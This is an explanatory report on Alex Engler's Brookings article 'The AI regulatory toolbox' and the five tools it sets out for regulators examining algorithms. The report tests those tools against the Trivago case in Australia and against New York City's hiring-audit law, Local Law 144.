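# Alex Engler's "The AI regulatory toolbox": how regulators can find out what algorithms do

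## The work that led to the article, 2021 to September 2023

The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, published Alex Engler's short article *The AI regulatory toolbox* in October 2023. Engler asks how government agencies can use their existing powers to find out what algorithms do to people and whether those algorithms break the law. He describes five tools: disclosure rules, audits, sandboxes (programmes in which a regulator and a developer examine a system together), the private firms that sell checks on algorithms, and complaints and whistleblowers. Engler was a fellow at Brookings at the time. He had previously worked as a data scientist for the research organisations MDRC and the Urban Institute and for the Washington city government, according to the profile *Alex Engler* from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF).

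An algorithmic system here means any software, from simple statistical scoring to modern AI, whose output makes or shapes a decision about people or about what they see. Companies use these systems to sort job applicants, price mortgages, screen tenants and decide what medical care an insurer will pay for. Rejected applicants often do not know that a program scored their application, let alone why the score was low.

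The agencies that enforce the law in these fields are often not much better placed. Discrimination in hiring is illegal whether a manager or a program does it, but an agency has to see the program at work to prove that it discriminates. In a plan for new legislation that Brookings published in August 2023, Engler wrote that many federal agencies lacked the authority to make companies keep their data, code and models, the authority to demand those materials, the technical skill to examine them, and the power to set rules for their use.

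Two terms recur in Engler's work. Algorithmic transparency means giving information about a system to the people affected, the public, other businesses or a regulator. An algorithmic audit is an evaluation of a system. The term can mean anything from a review of documents to tests of code, data and outputs, and Engler's argument began with this range of meanings.

### Why paid audits fall short

Engler's March 2021 Brookings paper, *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, deals with the software that employers buy to rank candidates. He did not assume that human recruiters do better, citing a meta-analysis of 28 studies that found no change in hiring discrimination against African Americans over 25 years, and he thought that well-built algorithms could reduce bias. He worried about the market, because fairness work takes skilled staff and costly data, while every vendor advertises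 "unbiased models" and employers have trouble telling careful vendors from careless ones. An independent audit could show which vendors are careful, but the vendor chooses and pays the auditor, so auditors who need clients have a reason to be lenient.

Financial auditors also have paying clients, so Engler asked what keeps them honest. Reputation is part of the answer, since Ernst & Young suffered when it missed an alleged $2 billion fraud at its client Wirecard, and its rivals presumably took note. Professional standards also limit how much an auditor may leave out. The state reinforces both, since accountants are liable if they take part in fraud or enable it through negligence, and tax authorities check accountants' work by auditing their clients. Engler found no equivalent for algorithms. A company does not go bankrupt because its hiring software discriminates. A rejected candidate who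 sues would often need data on many other candidates to prove discrimination, and the auditor who cleared the software would share no liability unless a contract provided for it.

He compared two audits that companies had made public. The usual measure in both was the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass a test, the ratio for women is 0.93. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the federal guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact.

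HireVue, which sells video interviews and games scored by software, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its algorithms. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) calls the audit "an extended conversation". ORCAA's staff read HireVue's documents, interviewed employees and outsiders about what could go wrong, ranked the concerns and helped to plan fixes. They covered one use case, a set of ready-made assessments for early-career hires, and accepted HireVue's assurances about which fixes it had carried out. Engler objected that ORCAA had neither analysed HireVue's data independently nor tested its models.

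The exercise did reveal that HireVue was setting aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they held too little content. The rate differed by ethnicity, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, and HireVue changed how it handled those answers. Engler was also a little hard on ORCAA when he complained that the audit missed the models most likely to be biased. The audit did leave out assessments built for individual clients, but ORCAA had pressed HireVue to pick a case that raised difficult fairness questions.

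HireVue's publicity of the audit is harder to defend. Engler wrote that the company misrepresented the audit in a press release. Readers at first had to sign a legal agreement to see the document, as VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* confirms. HireVue called the use case "representative" in a reply published in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021), but ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business.

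The other company, Pymetrics, gave researchers from Northeastern University its source code, documentation and data. It builds a separate model for each employer, based on games that the employer's staff play. According to Engler, the researchers examined seven models without telling the company in advance what they would look for, and created artificial data to stress the code. They also arranged to receive their grant before delivering results. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues call this a "cooperative audit" in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. They found that the software, as Pymetrics had promised, blocked the release of any model that failed the four-fifths rule in testing. They did not examine what happened to real applicants afterwards. Four of the eight people who signed the paper worked for Pymetrics, though the university team states that the company did not alter the methods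 or results.

Engler pointed out that academics with other income did the thorough audit, while a firm that depended on such contracts did the thin one. Two cases are weak evidence that money explains the difference, especially since Pymetrics also paid for its audit and opened its code voluntarily. They show more clearly how widely audits vary. The comparison with accounting better supports his claim that auditing "does not automatically produce accountability".

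As a remedy, he proposed defining what counts as an audit and having government enforce the definition. Under this definition, auditors should control what they publish, be paid before they report, test a representative sample of models, have unrestricted access to some combination of data, code and models, and not assume the company is acting in good faith. By that standard, he wrote, the HireVue exercise might count only as a case study or review.

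Enforcement would fall largely to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination. Engler wanted it to examine the limits of its own access to company data and to close a gap in the federal guidelines on employee selection. Under those guidelines, an employer can defend a test with unequal results by showing that it predicts job performance. Most hiring algorithms are built as prediction models, so nearly any of them could pass.

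### What Engler asked of the EEOC

In January 2023 Engler made the case to the EEOC in person. The agency's biographical note, *Alex C. Engler*, records that he had recently returned from Berlin and Brussels, where he worked on the European Union's AI Act. His statement, *Testimony of Alex C. Engler*, repeats that an independent audit market will not emerge without government enforcement, then discusses what the agency itself would need. He thought algorithms already made or significantly shaped most decisions about recruitment, task allocation, evaluation, pay and promotion at medium-sized and large businesses, but acknowledged that the survey evidence was limited and hard to interpret.

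Engler urged the EEOC to hire data scientists who specialise in regulatory compliance, and algorithmic auditors for investigations and lawsuits. These hires would add to its regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, skills, computing facilities and procedures an agency needs to use its legal powers.

He also proposed that the EEOC acquire and test hiring systems before it had a particular case to investigate. He modeled this on the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards body, which evaluates face recognition software from many vendors and publishes the results. Employers could then compare products without relying on the vendors' advertising. The analogy is imperfect because testers can give every face recognition program the same photographs, while a company like Pymetrics trains each model on perhaps 50 to 100 of one client's employees. With no single product to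 test, the EEOC would have to test a sample of models or the process that generates them.

### The request to Congress

By August 2023 Engler had a plan for legislation, the Critical Algorithmic Systems Classification, or CASC. Congress would give a list of agencies two new powers. The first was the administrative subpoena, an agency's legal order to hand over records or give testimony, here extended expressly to data, code, models and interviews with developers. The second was the power to write binding rules for a whole category of algorithmic system, such as software that analyses résumés. An agency could write such rules only if the category met three criteria:

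- **Risk.** The systems can harm people's access to health care, economic opportunity or essential services.
- **Extent.** Taken together across all providers, they affect either a large number of US residents or more than 25% of a particular group, such as a protected class or an occupation. Engler suggested about 500,000 people for the first test and conceded that no number was definitively correct.
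- **Authority.** They affect a process that Congress has already told the agency to regulate.

Under the 25% test, software used to evaluate a third of the workers in a small occupation could qualify even if it affected far fewer than 500,000 people. Engler also presented the extent criterion as protection for start-ups, because a new kind of system would begin below the threshold. But a small firm entering an established field such as résumé screening would not be protected, because the count covers every provider in the category.

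An agency would first notice a category of system in its field that may meet the criteria. It would then use subpoenas to study how companies build and use these systems, and what effects they have. If the category met the criteria, the agency would write rules through the ordinary federal process, with public comment. After that, it would keep using subpoenas to monitor compliance, revise the rules when necessary and take violators to court. The rules could require, among other things, accuracy tests, disclosure to the people affected, a way to correct wrong data or a human alternative, but the agency would choose only those that fit the risks it had found.

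Engler's standard example was hiring. He explained in FedScoop's *A new idea for AI regulation would give more authority* that the EEOC could raise its concerns with the companies that develop and deploy hiring systems, collect their data, code and models, and interview their staff. If it concluded that the systems put many people at risk, it could set a minimum standard for their use. The change would be largest for vendors, because at the time the EEOC could not directly enforce discrimination law against a company for developing and selling a biased tool. The employer who bought the tool therefore carried the legal risk for a design it might not understand.

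### One AI agency or many regulators

Others wanted a single regulator for the technology. R Street Institute (2023) cites two early proposals, Ryan Calo's case for a federal robotics commission in 2014 and Andrew Tutt's "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2016. Engler thought that for decisions about jobs, credit or housing, this would split one process between two authorities. The EEOC would oversee a recruiter who reads applications and the AI agency would oversee the program that ranks them, although most employers use both at once. He also expected that the new agency would have little expertise in employment or lending, and that its workload would grow as software took over more decisions, while the older regulators' work shrank. But he told FedScoop that a central body might be useful for online platforms and for large AI models themselves, neither of which CASC would cover.

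In *Proposing the CASC* (2023), Engler wrote that he did not believe his plan was the best possible intervention, and that most of the experts he had consulted did not either. He thought it would be better to update each civil rights and consumer protection law to account for algorithms, but he judged that politically fraught, partly because Congress might weaken the laws if they were reopened.

He also conceded that CASC would be slow. In 16 cases that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, studied in 2009, a federal rule took four years on average. That is as long as a presidential term, so a rule begun under one president could easily be unfinished when the next took office. Rules would also lag behind new uses of algorithms, and harm would continue in the meantime. Engler suggested a faster process, a list of systems that Congress would require agencies to regulate,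 and a few basic rights that individuals could enforce in court. He left the problem of staffing unsolved. An agency gains little from subpoenaing code that nobody there can read, and he suggested only that Congress could pair CASC with more money and technical hiring.

The proposal appeared shortly before Senator Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forums, a series of Senate meetings on AI policy, and Engler expected some offices to consider it seriously. A colleague at Brookings backed it and wanted Congress to act swiftly, but thought it unnecessary to make an agency prove a harm to health care, opportunity or essential services if Congress had already decided that the agency needed these powers. The colleague also doubted that CASC stayed within existing mandates, because authority over discrimination and privacy would be a new mission for any agency that did not already have it.

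In September 2023, a few weeks after Engler's plan appeared, a group of senators reintroduced a rival bill. The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* would have directed the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, to require companies to assess the impact of their automated decision systems. Engler had objected that the 2022 version left too little room for each field's regulator to write rules. The bill's sponsors introduced it again in September 2025, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group that supports it.

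The White House shares Engler's opposition to a central AI agency, though its aims differ. Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advises Congress not to create any new federal body to write AI rules, and to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards. It does not propose giving those regulators the subpoena powers that Engler thought they needed. The gap he had described remained in July 2026, when Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* that agencies have no explicit power to compel the technical data they need to investigate opaque systems.

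Cohen and colleagues, mostly legal scholars, also raise a difficulty for CASC. They argue that a law with only one enforcer has a single point of failure, because that agency can undo the law by choosing not to enforce it. Engler wanted only one agency to regulate each category of system, to avoid duplication. A captured or hostile EEOC would then leave the rules for hiring software unenforced, much as a captured AI agency would.

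CASC could not take effect until Congress passed it. In October 2023 Engler instead advised that "regulators should not wait idly for legislators to act". He argued that agencies should first establish what their present statutes allow, and carry out a gap analysis, a review of the powers, staff and skills they lack, to inform lawmakers. A 2019 executive order had told agencies to review their authority over AI, but apparently only the Department of Health and Human Services had done so, according to the Center for American Progress's *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Nobody had yet made a comprehensive survey of the government's existing powers.

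## The five tools and the advice to regulators, October 2023

Some agencies had started work without waiting for new laws. In the Brookings article, Engler names the Federal Trade Commission's technology office, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), new algorithm regulators in the Netherlands and Spain, and the bodies that oversee online platforms in Britain and the European Union. He groups their experiments under five tools, which differ in what they reveal and how much work they take.

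| Tool | What a regulator can learn | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules | What companies report about a system's data, design, accuracy and fairness | Power to require disclosure; few technical staff | Vague rules let companies pick flattering statistics |
| Audits | How a system works and what it does to people | Power to demand information; data scientists; sometimes a secure computing environment | Thorough audits are technically difficult |
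| Sandboxes | How developers design and use a system, often before release | Willing companies; audit skills; sometimes computers that can run many kinds of software | Heavy workload; risk to companies' intellectual property |
| Assurance firms | How private specialists test and monitor systems | Guidance to companies; regular contact with the firms | The firms depend on developers for revenue |
| Complaints and whistleblowers | What happens to individuals; what insiders know | A way to receive reports and follow them up | Individuals often cannot recognise an algorithmic wrong |

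### Disclosure and audits

A disclosure rule can serve the people a system affects, the general public, or other organisations. A rejected borrower might learn only that software was involved, or might also get some explanation of the decision. The public might get statistics on accuracy and fairness, a description of the data and design, or an algorithmic impact assessment, a broader study of the system's effects. Business customers and regulators can receive the most detail, because competitors are less likely to copy a company's work when it discloses in private.

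Agencies already had some authority of this kind. The CFPB had made clear that lenders who refuse credit must give the legally required explanation even when they use an algorithm. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of algorithmic systems. Companies including home insurers had answered requests for this information, though Engler calls their answers limited.

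Engler considered disclosure an appealing early step because it takes little expertise, and because other people can use the information even if the agency never does. Customers can choose between vendors, developers may notice that their product has fallen behind, journalists can expose a harmful system and civil society groups can sue. But the rule has to specify what companies must report. A hiring vendor with a vague duty to report on fairness could publish its results for men and women, where its software does well, and leave out those by ethnicity. To prevent this, an agency must understand a type of system well enough to write a narrow rule, so disclosure takes more expertise than he suggests.

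An audit lets the agency examine the system directly. Engler again uses the word broadly, here to include regulators' investigations. He argues that audits are good for finding flaws because regulators need not trust the developer's claims. This is true only of thorough audits, because an auditor who just reads the company's documents, as ORCAA largely did at HireVue, is still trusting the company.

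Thorough audits are far more likely to find harm, but they need data scientists who know how to evaluate algorithms, and may need a computing environment with safeguards for privacy and security. Audits also need legal authority. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can issue a civil investigative demand, which is an order to produce information. According to *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can demand data and code and, under some laws, compel people to attend interviews. The regulators add that inspecting the software alone is not enough. If a bank employee reviews a mortgage algorithm's recommendations, for example, the regulator has to examine that review too.

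### Sandboxes and assurance firms

A sandbox is usually voluntary, and less adversarial than an audit. The developer gets early advice on whether its system complies with the law, while the system is still easy to change, and may reach the market sooner if the law requires approval before release. The regulator sees how developers build and use a type of system, and can spot legal problems before anyone is harmed.

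Engler notes that "sandbox" has no specific technical definition. It can be a continuing exchange in which the company sends documents and the regulator sends comments, or a computing environment that both share. The European Parliament wanted every EU country to set up at least one, but it was unclear what each country would build. The OECD's *Regulatory sandboxes in artificial intelligence* (2023) describes sandboxes in which participating companies obtain a waiver from specific legal provisions or compliance processes, a feature Engler does not mention. Such a waiver suspends a rule that may protect people, whereas commenting on documents takes only the regulator's time.

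Regulators had more experience with sandboxes in other fields; over 50 countries had tried them for digital financial services. Engler especially valued the reports that Britain's Information Commissioner's Office publishes when a financial technology product leaves its sandbox, because they can explain in detail how a particular system can comply. Other companies can then learn from these reports.

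The main drawback of sandboxes is the workload. An agency that offers a shared computing environment needs all the skills of an auditor, plus computers that can run whatever software the participants bring. It may have to test phone apps, online platforms and physical products. If it holds a company's system for months, it also becomes a target for anyone who wants to steal the system. Engler therefore thought sandboxes were best suited to relatively high-stakes systems.

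The AI assurance industry consists of private firms that sell monitoring, evaluation, audits or compliance services. Weights & Biases sells software that helps developers build models and keeps past versions and data, which a regulator may later need to reproduce a result. Trustible documents systems and their compliance with particular rules. FairPlay AI tests for unfair outcomes in finance, and Babl AI and Eticas offer full audits. Most AI laws were still drafts, so the firms promised to improve clients' products as well as prepare clients for future rules.

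Engler suggested that agencies could influence the assurance market in several ways. They could encourage companies to use assurance tools, and possibly treat that as a sign of compliance. They could tell assurance firms which harms matter most in the fields they regulate. An agency worried about discrimination, for example, could urge the firms to offer clients a less discriminatory algorithm instead of only reporting the bias. Agencies could also draw attention to assurance firms that allow independent scrutiny, for instance by using consistent standards.

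Engler concedes that scrutiny is hard to arrange when developers pay for it. He mentions the problem only in a clause, although he based a whole paper on it in 2021. Treating the use of assurance tools as a sign of compliance is risky for the same reason, since a company could hire the most lenient firm. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum had found that auditors could enter the market with no check on their quality, except in highly regulated sectors such as health and aviation. It also thought that an audit without agreed standards can provide only advice.

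### Complaints and whistleblowers

Agencies can also rely on people to report problems. The EEOC invites reports of discrimination by AI systems and can open a formal investigation based on one. But a rejected applicant usually sees only the result and cannot tell whether the software treated similar applicants differently. People who compare their results have a better chance of detecting this. For example, a group of YouTube creators documented that the site appeared to remove advertising income from videos whose titles contained LGBTQ-related words.

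The engineers who build a system can often recognise harm that outsiders cannot. Engler's examples are Frances Haugen, who gave regulators and journalists thousands of pages of internal Facebook documents that contradicted the company's public statements, and Peter Zatko, who complained that Twitter let far too many employees see sensitive user data. Both disclosures led to congressional hearings. Engler notes that financial regulators pay some whistleblowers, and suggests that agencies consider direct reporting by whistleblowers where they cannot learn enough from outside. He does not discuss how to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, which would presumably be an engineer's first concern when deciding whether to report an employer.

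### The Trivago case

One of Engler's examples of an audit comes from a case that the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) brought against Trivago, a website that compares hotel prices. The court's judgments describe the audit in unusual detail.

Trivago's television advertisements promised "the ideal hotel for the best price". Next to each hotel in its search results, the site showed one offer in large green type and a few others in smaller type, with the rest behind a "More Deals" button. Most offers came from booking sites, which bid the fee they would pay Trivago for each click.

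The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020) explains how the software chose the green offer. It removed offers whose fee to Trivago fell below a minimum, then scored the rest mainly on room price and fee. The offer with the highest score appeared in green type. A more expensive room could therefore appear in green instead of a cheaper one if its seller paid Trivago more.

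In January 2018 the ACCC sent Trivago a legal demand for information. The answers showed that over 13 months users had clicked a green offer in about 20 million sessions, and an offer from the "More Deals" list in only 1.4 million. The ACCC sued in August 2018. Its computer science expert was Victor Bajanov, of the analytics firm Quantium, and Trivago's was David Parkes, a Harvard professor. They worked from documents that included source code, and from Trivago's data for four cities on three dates. Bajanov at first did not have the weights the software gave each factor, so he reverse engineered the scoring.

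The experts agreed that in 66.8% of listings the green offer was not the cheapest. In 95.9% of those cases, its seller had bid a higher fee than the seller of the cheapest offer. The green offer was within 1% of the lowest price in 63.1% of listings, including the third where it matched that price. In about 11% of listings, it cost over 10% more.

They disagreed about how much the fee mattered. Bajanov trained a machine-learning model to predict which offer would win, using the results Trivago had displayed or calculated on those dates. In his model, the fee accounted for 53% to 59% of the total importance of the factors, and the room price for 1% or less. Parkes varied the prices and fees and used Trivago's formula to see how the winner changed. By his method, price accounted for 45.5% to 60% and the fee for 34% to 45%.

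Neither had made a mistake. According to Parkes, the software favoured low prices so strongly that the offers with a serious chance all had similar prices, and the fee then decided between them. He compared this with apartments in his neighbourhood, which all rent for similar amounts because nobody visits an overpriced one. An analysis like Bajanov's would make natural light seem much more important to tenants than rent. The judge doubted that "tie-breaker" was the right word for the fee where the green offer cost substantially more than the cheapest. But the judge did not choose between the methods, because they answered different questions, and even on Parkes's figures the fee was a very significant factor. It would help an agency planning a similar audit to decide first which question matters under its law.

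Even with access to code and data, neither expert could examine how Trivago calculated a score it used to adjust the fees. Trivago said the score measured the quality of each booking site's web page, but the judge refused to accept this because the company called no employee to confirm it. Parkes also argued that a high fee was a sign of a better offer, such as one with free breakfast. The judge rejected this too, because neither expert could see how the booking sites set their bids.

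Trivago lost the case in January 2020 and an appeal that November. The Federal Court of Australia imposed penalties of A$44.7 million in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022). The ACCC had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had proposed no more than A$15 million. The court also barred Trivago for five years from presenting its green offers as the cheapest or most attractive when they were not.

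Over nearly three years, users had clicked about 57 million times on green offers that were not the cheapest. The two sides estimated that people who then booked paid about A$37 million more than the cheapest offers would have cost. The judge reduced this to about A$30 million to allow for cancellations. The ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers* gives about A$38 million. The penalty went to the Australian government, and the judge saw no evidence that Trivago had compensated anyone.

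The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum also lists the case among investigations that involved an algorithmic audit. It is fair to call the two experts' work an audit, but "investigation" better describes the whole case. The ACCC already suspected a particular breach, the experts wrote their reports after it had sued, and a court decided what the evidence proved. Trivago's breach was misleading people, through its advertisements and the green type, and the injunction still lets it rank offers by fee if it does not mislead anyone. Engler writes only that the ACCC audited Trivago and found that it was misleading consumers, which leaves out the lawsuit and how long the case took. Trivago's lawyers were already writing to the ACCC in September 2017, more than four and a half years before the penalty.

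### The advice to regulators, and what it leaves out

Engler ends with advice that applies whichever tool an agency chooses. The agency should catalogue the uses of algorithms emerging in its field, explore what its existing powers allow and hire people who understand the technology. It should also tell legislators about the gaps it finds, since they are far less likely to know the details of every field. He also recommends independent academic research, particularly on large online platforms, where the EU's Digital Services Act requires access to data for researchers. An agency might read the existing research before deciding which of the five tools to use.

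The Trivago case supports the advice about existing powers, because the ACCC won with a general law against misleading conduct and a general power to demand information. But Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, warn against relying on laws written for other purposes and industries. They compare this to shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change to the software harder. They want Congress to rebuild the government's regulation of technology and create a new expert agency.

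Engler opposed a central AI agency, but he also thought the old laws were insufficient and intended the gap analysis to help change them. His approach depends on legislators acting on what agencies tell them. If legislators do not act, agencies are left with the workarounds that Ramzanali and Lenhart describe.

The article is more useful as a list of options than as a guide to choosing between them. Engler does not estimate how often each tool uncovers harm or what it costs, and he sets no order of priority beyond calling disclosure an early step and reserving sandboxes for higher stakes. An agency that can afford three data scientists could not tell from the article whether to have them audit systems already in use or run a sandbox for new ones. Most of his examples are successes. He describes no audit that found nothing and no complaints office that nobody used, so readers cannot judge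 how typical the Trivago and Haugen cases are.

He also leaves out some powers that agencies in other fields use, such as on-site inspections and duties to create and store information, both of which Georgetown Law (2024) lists as monitoring tools. Record-keeping would have helped in Australia, where Trivago had no complete data on which clicks led to bookings, or on the room type and amenities in each offer, so the two sides had to estimate what consumers lost. Engler's August plan for Congress covered the power to make companies keep data, code and models, but he did not include that power among the five tools.

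Georgetown Law also recommends that regulators collect a company's internal communications, staff training materials and the measures it uses to judge employees' performance, to learn how it makes decisions. The Trivago judge had detailed evidence about the software but could not reach a conclusion about senior management's role in the breach.

The article seems to have drawn little published response, and no verifiable citation of it had come to light by December 2026.

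## Disclosure, paid audits and complaints tested in New York City, 2023 to 2025

New York City began enforcing a law on hiring algorithms in July 2023, three months before Engler's article appeared. The article does not discuss the law, which combines three of his five tools. Employers must disclose that they use such software and how different groups fare under it. Private auditors, paid by the employer or the software's vendor, produce the figures. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has relied mainly on complaints to find violations.

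### Who has to comply

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* forbids employers to screen applicants or candidates for promotion with an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. An independent auditor compares outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, which is much narrower than the audits Engler had in mind. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

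These duties fall on the employer, not the vendor, who usually knows far more about the software. The employer also decides whether the law applies to it. The law covers only software that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the department's rules, software does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

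A company that uses a program to score résumés needs an audit if it interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores. A company that uses the same program but gives the score the same weight as a recruiter's rating does not need one, and applicants cannot tell which company is which. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, the law also does not cover software that searches a bank of résumés for people to invite, because those people have not yet applied.

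### The impact ratio and the missing applicants

The main figure in a bias audit is again the impact ratio. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8, which is exactly the warning threshold of the four-fifths rule.

If the software also rejected 20 applicants who did not state their sex, the audit would leave them out and the published ratio would still be 0.8. If all 20 were women, 40 of 120 women would have advanced, and the women's true ratio would be about 0.67. If all 20 were men, 50 of 120 men would have advanced, and the women's true ratio would be 0.96. The same published figure could therefore be consistent with a serious disparity or almost none.

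If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants advanced, and the group of another *x* applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). The city requires employers to publish *x*, so readers can work out the range. For a small group, a modest *x* makes the range so wide that the published ratio means very little.

Some software scores applicants and leaves the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median of all applicants. An employer that interviews only the top tenth learns little from this, because two groups can have the same share of people above the median but very different shares in the top tenth.

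The law also sets no minimum ratio. In one worked example in the city's rules, a program scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Of the 16 Hispanic men, 12 score above the median, compared with 3 of the 12 Asian women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.33. An employer could post these results and keep using the program without violating Local Law 144, though it might well be violating the laws against discrimination.

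### Why a missing audit proves little

The first evidence of how employers responded came from a Cornell University study, *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). In October and November 2023, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers, a random sample drawn mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

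The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, or may have decided that they do not rely on it heavily enough for the law to apply. Others may still be looking for an auditor, may have posted the report somewhere the students did not look, or may be hiding a bad result. Outsiders cannot distinguish these cases, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They wrote to the employers to check, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for New York jobs. Notices were even harder to count than audit reports, because employers may send them by email and the students did not submit applications.

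Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths line. Wright and colleagues think this is more likely because employers with bad figures keep them private than because hiring software is that even-handed. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the line. Several firms reported having clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Auditors gain from stricter enforcement, so their estimate of the market deserves some caution, but they have less reason to invent clients who withheld reports.

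A lawyer might reasonably advise such clients to risk the city's fine. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. A published ratio of 0.6 could help the EEOC or a rejected applicant win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) did a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, for which they collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The team, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of one tool for one kind of position. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This need not contradict the Cornell figure, because a full audit contains 23 ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%.

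In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question and had been unsuccessful, which they concede is unlikely. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The lower figure is the better guide, though it still includes ratios that may not actually be below 0.8.

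Employers may not guess an applicant's missing race or sex from other information. If they have too little data for a statistically significant audit, the city lets them use test data, but it has set no requirements for that data. About 16% of the reports used test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so readers can't learn from those scores how the software treats real people. In another case, every group in the test data had the same selection rate.

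Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but an auditor may pool records from many employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the pooled result if it contributed some of its own data or has never used the tool before. Readers often cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Employers choose different cut-off scores, so the pooled average could hide an employer that rejects far more women than the others.

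JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington have posted reports that cover tools from HireVue, the company whose 2020 audit Engler had criticised. Gerchick and colleagues found so many identical figures in these reports that they think some of the results come from the same underlying analysis. The rules allow this, but an applicant to JetBlue may be reading mostly about people who applied to other companies.

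More than half of the audits (54%) also contained a plain mistake, an impact ratio above 1. The city's formula cannot produce such a ratio because it compares each group with the most successful one. For 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires employers to publish it. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

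### The complaint line

The department asks people who complain to name the software, describe any notice they received and explain the suspected violation. An applicant whose employer gave no notice will seldom know that software was used. In June 2025 the commissioner at the time told a city council committee that the department had not received a significant number of complaints, according to *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025).

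The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then checked how the department handled complaints. The Comptroller's report of December 2025 covers July 2023 to June 2025. Staff called 311, the city's general help line, with test complaints about hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was advised to take the complaint to the employer. Neither account gives the number of calls, so the percentage may rest on only a few. Even so, because test complaints failed to reach the department, the low number of complaints is very poor evidence that employers were complying.

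The Comptroller's staff also repeated a review in which the department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. They found at least 17 possible violations, involving the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. Nobody has established how many of the 17 are real violations. In its own review, the department had not used its enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both. It had taken the 32 companies from lists compiled at Cornell and the ACLU, so it reviewed only employers known to have published an audit.

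In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, checks that employers renew their audits each year, and more help from technical experts. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violators without them. It also would not commit to fully investigating the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

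Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department has this power but rarely used it. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would profit from stricter enforcement. DCI also produced a fifth of the reports in the ACLU study, including those on HireVue's tools.

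### Expertise and the market for audits

Engler's article presents disclosure as a tool that requires little expertise from government. New York came close to testing that claim directly. The commissioner testified that her department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and received no new resources when the city passed the law. The department still had to define a covered tool, an independent auditor and a valid calculation, which took two rounds of draft rules and public hearings. Its later review of 32 companies suggests that it also lacked the skill, or at least the time, to recognise a poor audit.

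New York prescribed the formula and printed sample tables, which avoided the vague wording Engler had warned against. But employers still had wide discretion over whether they were covered and what data went into the formula. To anticipate this, the city would have needed to know how recruiters use scores and how often applicants leave the questions about race and sex blank.

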